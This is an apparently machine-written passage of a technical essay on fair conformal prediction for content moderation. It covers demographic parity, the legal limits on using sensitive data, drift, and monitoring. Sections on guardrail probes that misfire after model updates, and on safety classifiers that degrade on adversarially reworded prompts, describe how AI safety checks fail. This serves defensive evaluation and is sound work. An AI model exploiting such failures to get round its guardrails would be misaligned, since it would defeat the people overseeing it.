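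Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, proved that the best rule has this form for a single yes/no decision and two groups. They conclude that such a rule implicitly estimates the group and so indirectly treats people differently. It may also rely on features unrelated to the outcome because they help predict the group. In moderation, a spelling common in one community could move a post's cutoff even if the spelling has no bearing on whether the post is harmful.

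The rule uses group probabilities, so it avoids some of the harm caused by guessing a single group for each user. In simulations by Generali Lince and colleagues, assigning everyone to their most likely group left much of the gap between the groups' predictions, while using the probabilities closed it. But the probabilities have to be accurate, so the platform still needs some posts with true group labels.

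Not knowing a user's group can also reduce accuracy. A platform that knows the group can still use any rule that ignores it, so the lowest risk achievable under parity is the same or higher when the group is unknown.

Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, used probable group membership to equalise coverage instead of inclusion rates. Their method learns each group's probability from the classifier's output and the candidate label, then sets thresholds from those probabilities. They tested it on toxic comments from Civil Comments, with 16 overlapping groups that combined eight identities mentioned in the text with the two labels. It came closest to equal coverage when the calibration data held more than about 500 comments per group on average. With 250, a simpler method that used only the labels did better. The comments are closer to moderation than most test data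 in this field, but the groups are again the people mentioned. The method also guarantees only coverage, so it doesn't limit differences in ambiguity.

### Identical posts with different outcomes

Suppose two people post the joke about the finale, which scores 0.55. With the parity cutoffs from the twenty-post example, the platform removes it at once if the author is in group A and sends it to a reviewer if the author is in group B. If the joke scored 0.45, the platform would remove one copy and publish the other. The author of the removed copy would have an obvious complaint, because the only relevant difference is the author's group.

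One reply is that identical treatment isn't fair if the scores are biased. If a classifier overrates harm in dialect, a dialect post at 0.55 may be less harmful than a post in standard English with the same score, and different cutoffs can correct for that. This argument is good when different posts get the same score, but weaker when users in different groups post the same text. The meaning of a slur may depend on who uses it, but the meaning of the joke about the finale does not. Enforcing parity also moves the cutoffs whether or not the scores are biased.

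Another reply is that removing the group from the input creates a different unfairness. The rule above gives identical posts identical answers, but Divol and Gaucher proved that such rules can treat two users from the same group in the wrong order. The user whose post is less likely to be harmful may have it removed while the other's stays up, because the first post looks more typical of a group with a lower cutoff. They show that this happens whenever the correction reverses some decisions in each direction and no post reveals its user's group with certainty. It cannot happen if the platform knows the groups, since all members of a group then face the same cutoffs.

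The complaint is weaker when the group affects only who gets a human review. The rule that equalises only the ambiguity rate always keeps the classifier's most likely label in the set. With two labels, a platform using this rule may send one copy of a post to a reviewer and decide the other automatically, but it never publishes one copy and removes the other without review. This is another reason to prefer the rule to full parity, provided that reviewers apply the same standard to everyone.

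### The law in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the main limits in Europe. Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, or that concern health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. A platform therefore cannot avoid it by inferring ethnicity from dialect. Article 9 does not cover gender or age, but the ordinary rules on personal data still apply to them.

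The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and added an article on sensitive data. The first paragraph of that article, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Article 4a*, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data exceptionally, to the extent strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed to cover providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. EU data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported.

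Ordinary content moderation is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring among its examples of such uses. The first paragraph of Article 4a therefore does not allow a platform to look up users' ethnicity for an ordinary harm classifier. The platform would need another legal basis. Apart from Article 4a and one other article, the Act leaves the GDPR intact, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

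Even for high-risk systems, correcting bias may not justify looking up a sensitive attribute for every decision. The 2024 version of Article 10(5) required providers to delete the data once they had corrected the bias. A rule that uses groups only for calibration fits that requirement much better than one that needs them permanently. The Act also bans biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics, so guessing an author's race from a profile photograph would be especially risky.

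The GDPR may change. On 21 October 2026 the EU member states agreed on a negotiating position that would release personal data for AI training, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The campaign group noyb objected in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that the change would create "massive loopholes for AI". The position is not yet law, and permission to train AI on personal data would not necessarily allow platforms to moderate people differently by ethnicity.

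US law varies by sector. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, Dong and Wang note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted the collection of demographic data. Neither law governs comment moderation, but the parity method treats scores in almost exactly the way the employment rule forbids. A company that uses one classifier for several purposes should therefore be careful.

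Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms above a minimum size to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by each official language of the member states, but not by gender, ethnicity or dialect.

Reports that give error rates by language may not show whose posts wait for review. A classifier may have the same error rate in two languages but send 5% of posts to reviewers in one and 30% in the other. Error rates also depend on how a platform counts errors. If it counts only removals reversed on appeal, it misses wrong removals that nobody appealed and harmful posts that stayed up. Also publishing the ambiguity rate for each language (the share of posts sent to reviewers) would show the difference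 in review rates, but not the missed errors.

### Language as the group variable

Language is probably the most practical grouping for setting cutoffs. A platform can detect it from the post without profiling the author, and very large platforms already have to report accuracy by language. Differences between languages can also be large, as Vangala and Navya's experiments with African languages showed. A separate cutoff for each language is easier to defend than one for each ethnicity, because identical posts are nearly always in the same language and so get the same answer.

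There may be a better reason than convenience to group users by language. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, mentions researchers who would replace standard demographic groups with variables closer to the cause of a disparity. If a classifier does badly because it was trained on little Somali text, the language is closer to the cause than the author's nationality. Dialect has the same advantage, though it is harder to detect and may reveal ethnic origin.

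Language detection also makes errors, especially on short posts, posts that mix languages, and posts written in a script unusual for their language. If the harm classifier also performs poorly on these posts, wrong language labels will leave some of the gap in place, as wrong group labels did above.

The bigger problem is that grouping users by language, like any broad grouping, can hide differences within each group. Equal rates for English and Spanish don't show whether rates are also equal for women and men, speakers of a minority dialect, or religious minorities who write in the majority's language. The EU's reporting categories would also miss people in Europe who write in Arabic or Ukrainian, since neither is an official language of a member state.

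A platform could set cutoffs by language and use occasional audits to check for other disparities. For dialect, it could ask volunteers to describe how they write, then compare ambiguity rates without storing a label on anyone's account. This would need a valid legal basis, and volunteers may differ from other users, but no one would get a different cutoff because of a guess about who they are. If the audit found a gap, the platform could retrain the classifier on more text in that dialect, which would help its speakers whether or not they had volunteered.

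## Which guarantees fail when content changes after deployment?

A platform sets its cutoffs on past posts and applies them to future ones. The bounds that Cohen and colleagues proved for parity and average set size hold only if past and future posts come from the same distribution. Even then, the risk has no fixed limit.

Posts can change in several ways after deployment, and a change that breaks one guarantee may leave others intact. The table assumes that the platform keeps its old cutoffs.

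| What changes | Demographic parity | Average size | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of all posts | holds | holds | same within each group, but the overall figure moves |
| What the texts mean, but not the texts | holds | holds | can rise unnoticed |
| The texts that a group writes | can fail | can fail | can rise |
| The classifier | can fail until the platform resets the cutoffs | can fail until the platform resets the cutoffs | can rise or fall |

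### When the mix of groups changes

Suppose group B's share of all posts rises from 10% to 30%, while each group keeps writing the same kinds of posts. Parity still holds because it depends only on rates within each group. The average set size doesn't change either, because under parity each group's average is β, so any mixture of the groups also averages β.

A single cutoff for everyone lacks this protection. Suppose it gives group A an average of 1.05 labels and group B an average of 1.30, and group B's share of posts rises from 10% to 30% while each group writes as before. The overall average rises from 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 1.30 = 1.075 to 0.7 × 1.05 + 0.3 × 1.30 = 1.125. With two labels and no empty sets, the share of posts that go to review rises from 7.5% to 12.5%, so the platform would need two-thirds more reviewers.

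The risk within each group also stays the same, but the overall risk can change because it is an average weighted by group size. In the earlier example with twenty posts, the parity cutoffs gave expected misses of 9.4% in group A and 17.0% in group B. The overall figure is 13.2% if the groups are equally large and 15.5% if group B writes 80% of the posts. The old cutoffs may also no longer be the best ones that satisfy parity, because their formula divides each adjustment by the group's share.

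### When meanings change

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult in Britain. Reclaimed slurs change in the opposite direction. A platform can also cause such a change, for instance by banning a slogan it used to allow. In each case the text's true label changes, but the classifier still gives it the old score.

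Parity and average size depend only on scores and groups, so both hold as before, but the risk guarantee may not. Suppose 3% of group B's posts contain a slur that its members have reclaimed, and the classifier returns only "harmful" for all of them. Once a careful reviewer would judge these posts acceptable, group B's risk is 3 percentage points higher. The inclusion rates and the length of the review queue stay the same, so a moderation team would see nothing unusual on its dashboard.

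Recalibrating on new posts wouldn't help. The method needs only unlabelled posts for calibration, and without true labels the platform would compute the same cutoffs again.

### When a group writes different texts

A group's posts may change because of an election, a new joke format or an attempt to evade the filter. The scores then change too, and all three guarantees can fail.

One can still bound how far parity fails. The total variation distance between two distributions of texts is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. If new kinds of posts replace 5% of what a group used to write, the distance between the group's old and new distributions is at most 5%. This distance is d_A for group A and d_B for group B.

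With fixed cutoffs, the texts from group A whose prediction sets contain "harmful" are one such collection. The group's inclusion rate can therefore change by at most d_A. Let r be the old rate and r′ the new one. Then

|r′_A − r′_B| ≤ |r_A − r_B| + |r′_A − r_A| + |r′_B − r_B| ≤ |r_A − r_B| + d_A + d_B.

The parity gap grows by at most the sum of the two distances. With d_A = 5% and d_B = 2%, a gap of 1 percentage point can grow to at most 8. The same bound applies to the gap in ambiguity rates, for any number of labels, because the texts that receive two or more labels are also a fixed collection. A group's risk changes by at most the group's distance if meanings stay the same. A group's average set size can change by up to K − 1 times that distance if no sets are empty.

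*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) proves a general bound of this form, in which unfairness grows by no more than a rate for each group times the amount that group has shifted. The rate is one when unfairness is measured by inclusion rates and shift by total variation distance. In the paper's US census example, an income classifier trained on 2014 data can become less accurate and less fair when reused on 2018 data.

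The bound is pessimistic because it allows for every new text in one group to gain a label and every new text in the other to lose it. It is also hard to use, because nobody can directly measure the distance between two distributions of texts. It is most useful before a change, when a platform has to guess how much parity might worsen. Once the new posts have arrived, the platform can measure the inclusion rates instead.

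### When one group posts more harmful content

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies a special case that allows exact answers. It assumes that the share of harmful cases within a group changes, but that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before.

Let h be the share of a group's posts that are harmful. If the classifier includes "harmful" in its sets for 90% of harmful posts and 10% of innocent ones, the group's inclusion rate is 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h). When h rises from 2% to 6%, perhaps during a conflict involving that community, the rate rises from 11.6% to 14.8%. If the other group's posts stay the same, two groups that had equal rates now differ by 3.2 points.

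Asiaee and Aryan prove that parity cannot hold both before and after such a change unless the classifier is useless or the changes in the two groups happen to cancel out. They also say that parity still holds if the harmful shares change by the same factor in both groups, but this contradicts their own formula. Doubling shares of 2% and 12% adds 2 percentage points in the first group and 12 in the second, so if the classifier works equally well in both, the second group's inclusion rate rises six times as much as the first's.

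Conditions that compare only posts with the same true label still hold when only the proportion of harmful posts changes. This favours an equal ambiguity rate among innocent posts, the target that seemed best for a platform worried about waiting times. If innocent posts look the same as before, the same share of them goes to review, however many harmful posts a group writes.

New cutoffs can largely restore parity. In a simulation, Asiaee and Aryan swapped two groups' shares of positive cases, which were 30% and 50%. With the old cutoffs, the parity gap was 10.6 points. Choosing new cutoffs for each group on unlabelled data reduced the gap to 2.3 points, or to 2.0 when the predicted probabilities were also corrected for the new shares. This lowered accuracy by about 2%, and the difference between the groups' error rates grew from 2.9 points to about 15.

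Under their assumption, a platform can estimate the new risk without new labels. It knows how often the label "harmful" appears for harmful and for innocent posts, so it can calculate h, the new share of harmful posts, from the new inclusion rate: (14.8% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 6%. It then weights the old miss rates for harmful and innocent posts by their new shares to get the new risk. But if a new insult has caused the change, harmful posts no longer look the same as before, and the estimate will be wrong without any warning.

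### How much do harm classifiers drift?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Hatevolution*, in which Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. On later posts, most models were worse at detecting hateful content and better at recognising acceptable content. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60.

These scores exaggerate the decline because F1 depends on the share of posts that are hateful. Approximate counts calculated from the published scores fit a sample of 120 posts from 2017, half of them hateful, and about 700 posts from 2022, 30% of them hateful. With these counts, GPT-4o found 80% of the hateful posts in both years. It wrongly flagged 30% of the acceptable posts in 2017 and 36% in 2022, but chance could explain the difference because the 2017 sample is so small. Perspective found 35% of the hateful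 posts in 2017 and 33% in 2022.

For these two models, the falling F1 mostly reflects a smaller share of hateful posts. Asiaee and Aryan describe this change, which could break parity even though the classifier has not become worse at recognising hateful or non-hateful posts. However, *HALTT* (2026), which presents a dictionary of hateful terms covering more than a century, cites earlier studies that consistently found sharp drops in performance on texts written long before or after the training data. Those drops may also depend partly on the mix of posts, which is worth checking.

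New words are a clearer problem. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined word that means the same thing. Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of cases, GPT-4o in 9.4%, and Perspective in 2.9%. New words usually spread through some communities before others, so they will probably affect some groups' scores first.

Standard benchmarks don't predict which models will perform well when content changes. The models' rankings on four well-known hate-speech benchmarks correlated weakly and negatively with their rankings on the dated posts, between −0.15 and −0.28. With only 20 models, none of these correlations differs clearly from zero.

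The largest drop comes from texts that people deliberately reworded. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier, using only ordinary prompts, to sort chatbot prompts into 14 categories, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5% on 834 ordinary test prompts but 59.1% on 793 prompts with adversarial wording. Neither this test nor *Hatevolution* compared groups of authors, so they don't show whether the effect would differ between groups.

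### When the classifier changes

A new version of a classifier scores the same posts differently, so the old cutoffs no longer produce the intended inclusion rates, even if the new version is better.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. Across 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

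The AUC, a common quality check, would not have revealed this. It depends only on the order of the scores, and it never changed by more than 0.0058. If an update adds 0.1 to every score, the order stays the same, but many harmless prompts may cross the threshold.

Shire and Kim did not compare user groups. But if an update raises scores more for one dialect than for another, the inclusion rates diverge and the platform immediately loses parity. A platform that rents its classifier from another company may not know about the update.

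Recalibration is an easy fix. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. The parity method doesn't even require knowing which posts are harmless, so the platform can recalibrate it on recent unlabelled posts. Parity and average size then hold again, with the usual sampling error. The platform still needs labelled posts to find out whether the new version has a lower risk.

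### Conformal methods for changing data

Researchers have adapted conformal prediction to changing data in two main ways. Both protect coverage, not parity.

Weighted conformal prediction adjusts old calibration data by weighting each post according to how common such texts are now compared with when the data was collected. It then computes its cutoff from the weighted posts. *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness (C3F)* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025), a short theoretical paper without experimental results, does this separately for each group. Its method requires accurate weights, labelled calibration posts and texts whose meanings have not changed. Uneven weights also reduce the effective number of calibration posts. In the paper's bound, if the average squared weight is 4, a group's 400 posts count as only 100. Weighting also cannot correct for a slang term that never occurred in the calibration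 data.

Weighting would be largely unnecessary for parity. It helps when a platform has many new posts but no labels for them. Inclusion rates don't depend on labels, so the platform can calibrate on the new posts themselves.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the cutoff after every item. If the set missed the true label, the method loosens the cutoff so that later sets can include more labels. Otherwise, it tightens the cutoff slightly. With a target of 90% coverage, each miss moves the cutoff nine times as far as each success, so the movements balance when one set in ten misses. This keeps long-run coverage near 90% for any sequence of items, even one chosen by an adversary.

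Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, extended this to groups, which may overlap. Each group has its own adjustment, and an item's cutoff combines the adjustments of all the groups it belongs to. The method brings every group's coverage close to the target, but it requires the groups to be specified beforehand and the true label to be supplied after each prediction. A platform that had people label every post would have little need for a classifier. The guarantee is also weakest for rare groups, because a group's surplus of misses can grow with the square root of the total number of items. After a million posts, that is 1,000 misses, up to a constant, which is 0.1% of a group that wrote nearly all of them but 10% of a group that wrote 10,000. In the paper's experiments, the adjustments that determine this error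 stayed much smaller than the theory allows.

The speed of the adjustments matters too. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports simulations of 50 groups, some of them rare, with an abrupt change after a long stable period. Methods whose adjustment speed had been tuned for the stable period reacted poorly, while the paper's method, which needs no such tuning, stayed reliable.

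Two other approaches work with a fixed calibration set. The method of Bairaktari and colleagues, which can handle probable group membership, keeps its coverage when the sizes of the groups change. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a second model to predict where the classifier is likely to be wrong, and aims for the same coverage on easy and hard items rather than across groups of users.

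None of these methods gives demographic parity for sets when texts change, but the rule of Gibbs and Candès can with a small modification, and without any labels. Suppose "harmful" should appear in a share r of each group's sets. After each post from a group, the platform raises that group's cutoff by η(1 − r) if the post's set contained "harmful" and lowers it by ηr if it did not, where η is a small step such as 0.01.

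After n posts from the group, the cutoff has moved by η times the difference between the number of inclusions and rn. It cannot move far, because a cutoff above 1 includes nothing and starts to fall, while a cutoff below 0 includes everything and starts to rise. The group's inclusion rate is therefore within (1 + 2η)/(ηn) of r, whatever the group writes. For η = 0.01 and 10,000 posts, that is about 1 percentage point. Doing the same for each label, with rates that add up to β, also keeps the average set size close to β.

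Updating the cutoffs continuously guarantees parity only as a long-run average, so parity could fail in one direction for days and then in the other. Two identical posts from the same group could get different answers an hour apart, and a coordinated burst of posts could shift a group's cutoffs. Resetting the cutoffs every week would be easier to explain to users, but neither approach limits the risk.

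Formal verification would give a guarantee that doesn't depend on how common different texts are. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, drew boxes around a classifier's internal representations of known toxic texts, then calculated the lowest score anywhere inside each box. If that score were above the threshold, the classifier would catch everything in the box until its next update. None of the three toxicity classifiers they trained passed. But some points in a box may not correspond to any real text, and Kezins and colleagues could not turn the failing points back into sentences, so it is unclear how many harmful posts the classifiers would miss.

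### Learning only from items sent for labelling

The method of Skalse and colleagues comes closer to how moderation works, because it never learns whether its own predictions were right. For each item, it either returns a prediction set or asks for the true label, but not both. It works as follows:

1. The operator picks a list of possible margins between 0 and 1. A prediction set contains every label whose score is within the margin of the highest score, so a margin of 0 gives only the top label and a margin of 1 gives all labels.
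2. With a small fixed probability, the method sends the item to a person and learns the true label. It then works out how each margin would have done. A margin earns nothing if its set would have missed the true label, and otherwise earns more the smaller it is.
3. The rest of the time, it draws a margin at random and returns the set. Margins with higher estimated total earnings are much more likely to be drawn.

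The method selects items for labeling at random, so the few labels it receives represent all the items. It scales up each result to account for the unlabeled items.

Let c be the parameter that sets the balance between high coverage and small sets. (Skalse and colleagues call it β, but it is not an average size.) With T items and |M| possible margins, the expected coverage is at least

c − (2√(ln |M|) + 1) / T^(1/3),

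and the expected share of items sent for labelling is 1/T^(1/3). This holds for any classifier and any sequence of items fixed in advance. It even counts every item sent to a person as a miss.

The bound is loose without a lot of data. With six margins and a million items, the method uses 10,000 labels and guarantees coverage of at least c minus 3.7 percentage points. With the 6,404 rewritten prompts in one experiment, it guarantees only c minus 20 points. Actual coverage was higher than the bound. With c = 0.75 and 64 margins, the sets covered 72.1% of those prompts and held 2.99 labels on average. With only eight margins, coverage was 77.6%, but the average set held 5.75 labels. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, reached similar coverage with smaller sets. Skalse and colleagues found this gap surprisingly small, given that their method used only about 5% of the labels.

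So the method keeps its coverage when prompts get harder, but its sets get larger. Cohen and colleagues' method, recalibrated on the new prompts, would keep set size the same but miss the true label more often. A moderation team with a fixed number of reviewers may not be able to handle the larger sets. Skalse and colleagues point out that no method can limit set size under such general conditions, since the true label might always be the one the classifier scores as least likely.

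The guarantee also weakens when reviews are slow. If a label can arrive up to n items late, the shortfall in the bound grows by a factor of n^(1/3). A delay of 1,000 posts makes the shortfall ten times as large, which raises it from 3.7 to 37 points in the example with a million items. The proof assumes that people don't adapt their posts to the method's decisions, but spammers do.

Above all, the guarantee covers only the average over all users. Overall coverage can be 90% when it is 92% for a group that writes nine-tenths of the posts and 72% for the other group. A platform could run a separate copy for each group, each with its own guarantee, but for a group with 10,000 posts the shortfall would be 17 points. The copies would also make coverage, but not ambiguity, more equal, because the group with the harder posts would get larger sets.

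### What to monitor

A platform can check parity and size on ordinary traffic. To check the risk, people have to label posts. Keeping a fixed collection of old posts also helps to tell the possible causes apart:

| What the platform measures regularly | New labels needed? | What a change suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of posts | no | the mix of users has changed |
| The classifier's scores on the old posts | no | someone has updated the classifier |
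| Inclusion rates, average size and ambiguity rate in each group | no | if the scores on old posts are stable, a group is writing different texts |
| People's labels for the old posts | yes | meanings or rules have changed |
| Misses in a random sample of new posts | yes | the risk has changed, for whatever reason |

*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) treats parity as a property to check while a system runs, with an alarm when the gap between groups exceeds a chosen tolerance. The tolerance has to allow for chance variation. If "harmful" appears in 10% of sets and each of two groups writes 10,000 posts a week, the measured gap has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, so an alarm set at 1.3 points would rarely be false. If one group writes only 400 posts, the threshold would have to rise to about 4.5 points. If the platform infers which group each user belongs to,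 the measured gap will usually be too small, as the previous section explained.

Monitoring these rates works better than looking for any change in the scores. Shire and Kim compared several checks across many layers of the updated models. One estimated the false-alarm rate from the average and spread of the scores for stored harmless prompts. It detected 92% of the cases in which that rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 10% of the other cases. A check based on the AUC detected 2% of these large changes. A general statistical test for changed scores detected more of them than the estimate did, but wrongly flagged almost half of the other cases.

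The labels that reviewers already produce can't reliably estimate the risk, because reviewers see only the posts with ambiguous sets. With two possible labels, every ambiguous set contains both, so it always contains the true one. The risk measured on reviewed posts would therefore be zero however many mistakes the classifier made, since all the misses are among the posts that nobody reviewed. With more than two labels, ambiguous sets can miss the true one, but their miss rate may be very different from that of the posts the platform decides automatically.

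The platform therefore has to have people label a random sample of automatically decided posts from each group. Suppose β = 1.2, so the platform decides 80% of posts automatically, and reviewers find 50 mistakes among 1,000 of these decisions. The group's risk is then 0.8 × 5% = 4%, give or take about 1 point. The reviewers should not see the classifier's answer first, and they need to know how the group currently uses its words.

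Harmful posts that the platform has published are rarer. If they make up 1% of automatic decisions, labeling 1,000 of those decisions at random will find about ten. The platform can find more by sampling higher-scoring posts more often and giving each of them less weight in the estimate. But every post needs some chance of selection, because a post containing a new insult may score very low, and a sample of only high-scoring posts would miss it.

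Another model cannot replace these labels. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guard model's decision is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, even the best had an average gap of about 20 points between its confidence and its accuracy. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and another guard model, WildGuard, are among the strongest classifiers, but their own confidence estimates are less reliable. The models in *CorrectGuard* were still good at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be correct, so a platform could use one to choose which posts to sample more often.

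New cutoffs will bring the inclusion rates back together if they drift apart. But if the random sample shows more misses in one group, new cutoffs may reduce those misses only by making the queue longer, and the platform has to retrain the classifier on newly labelled posts from that group.
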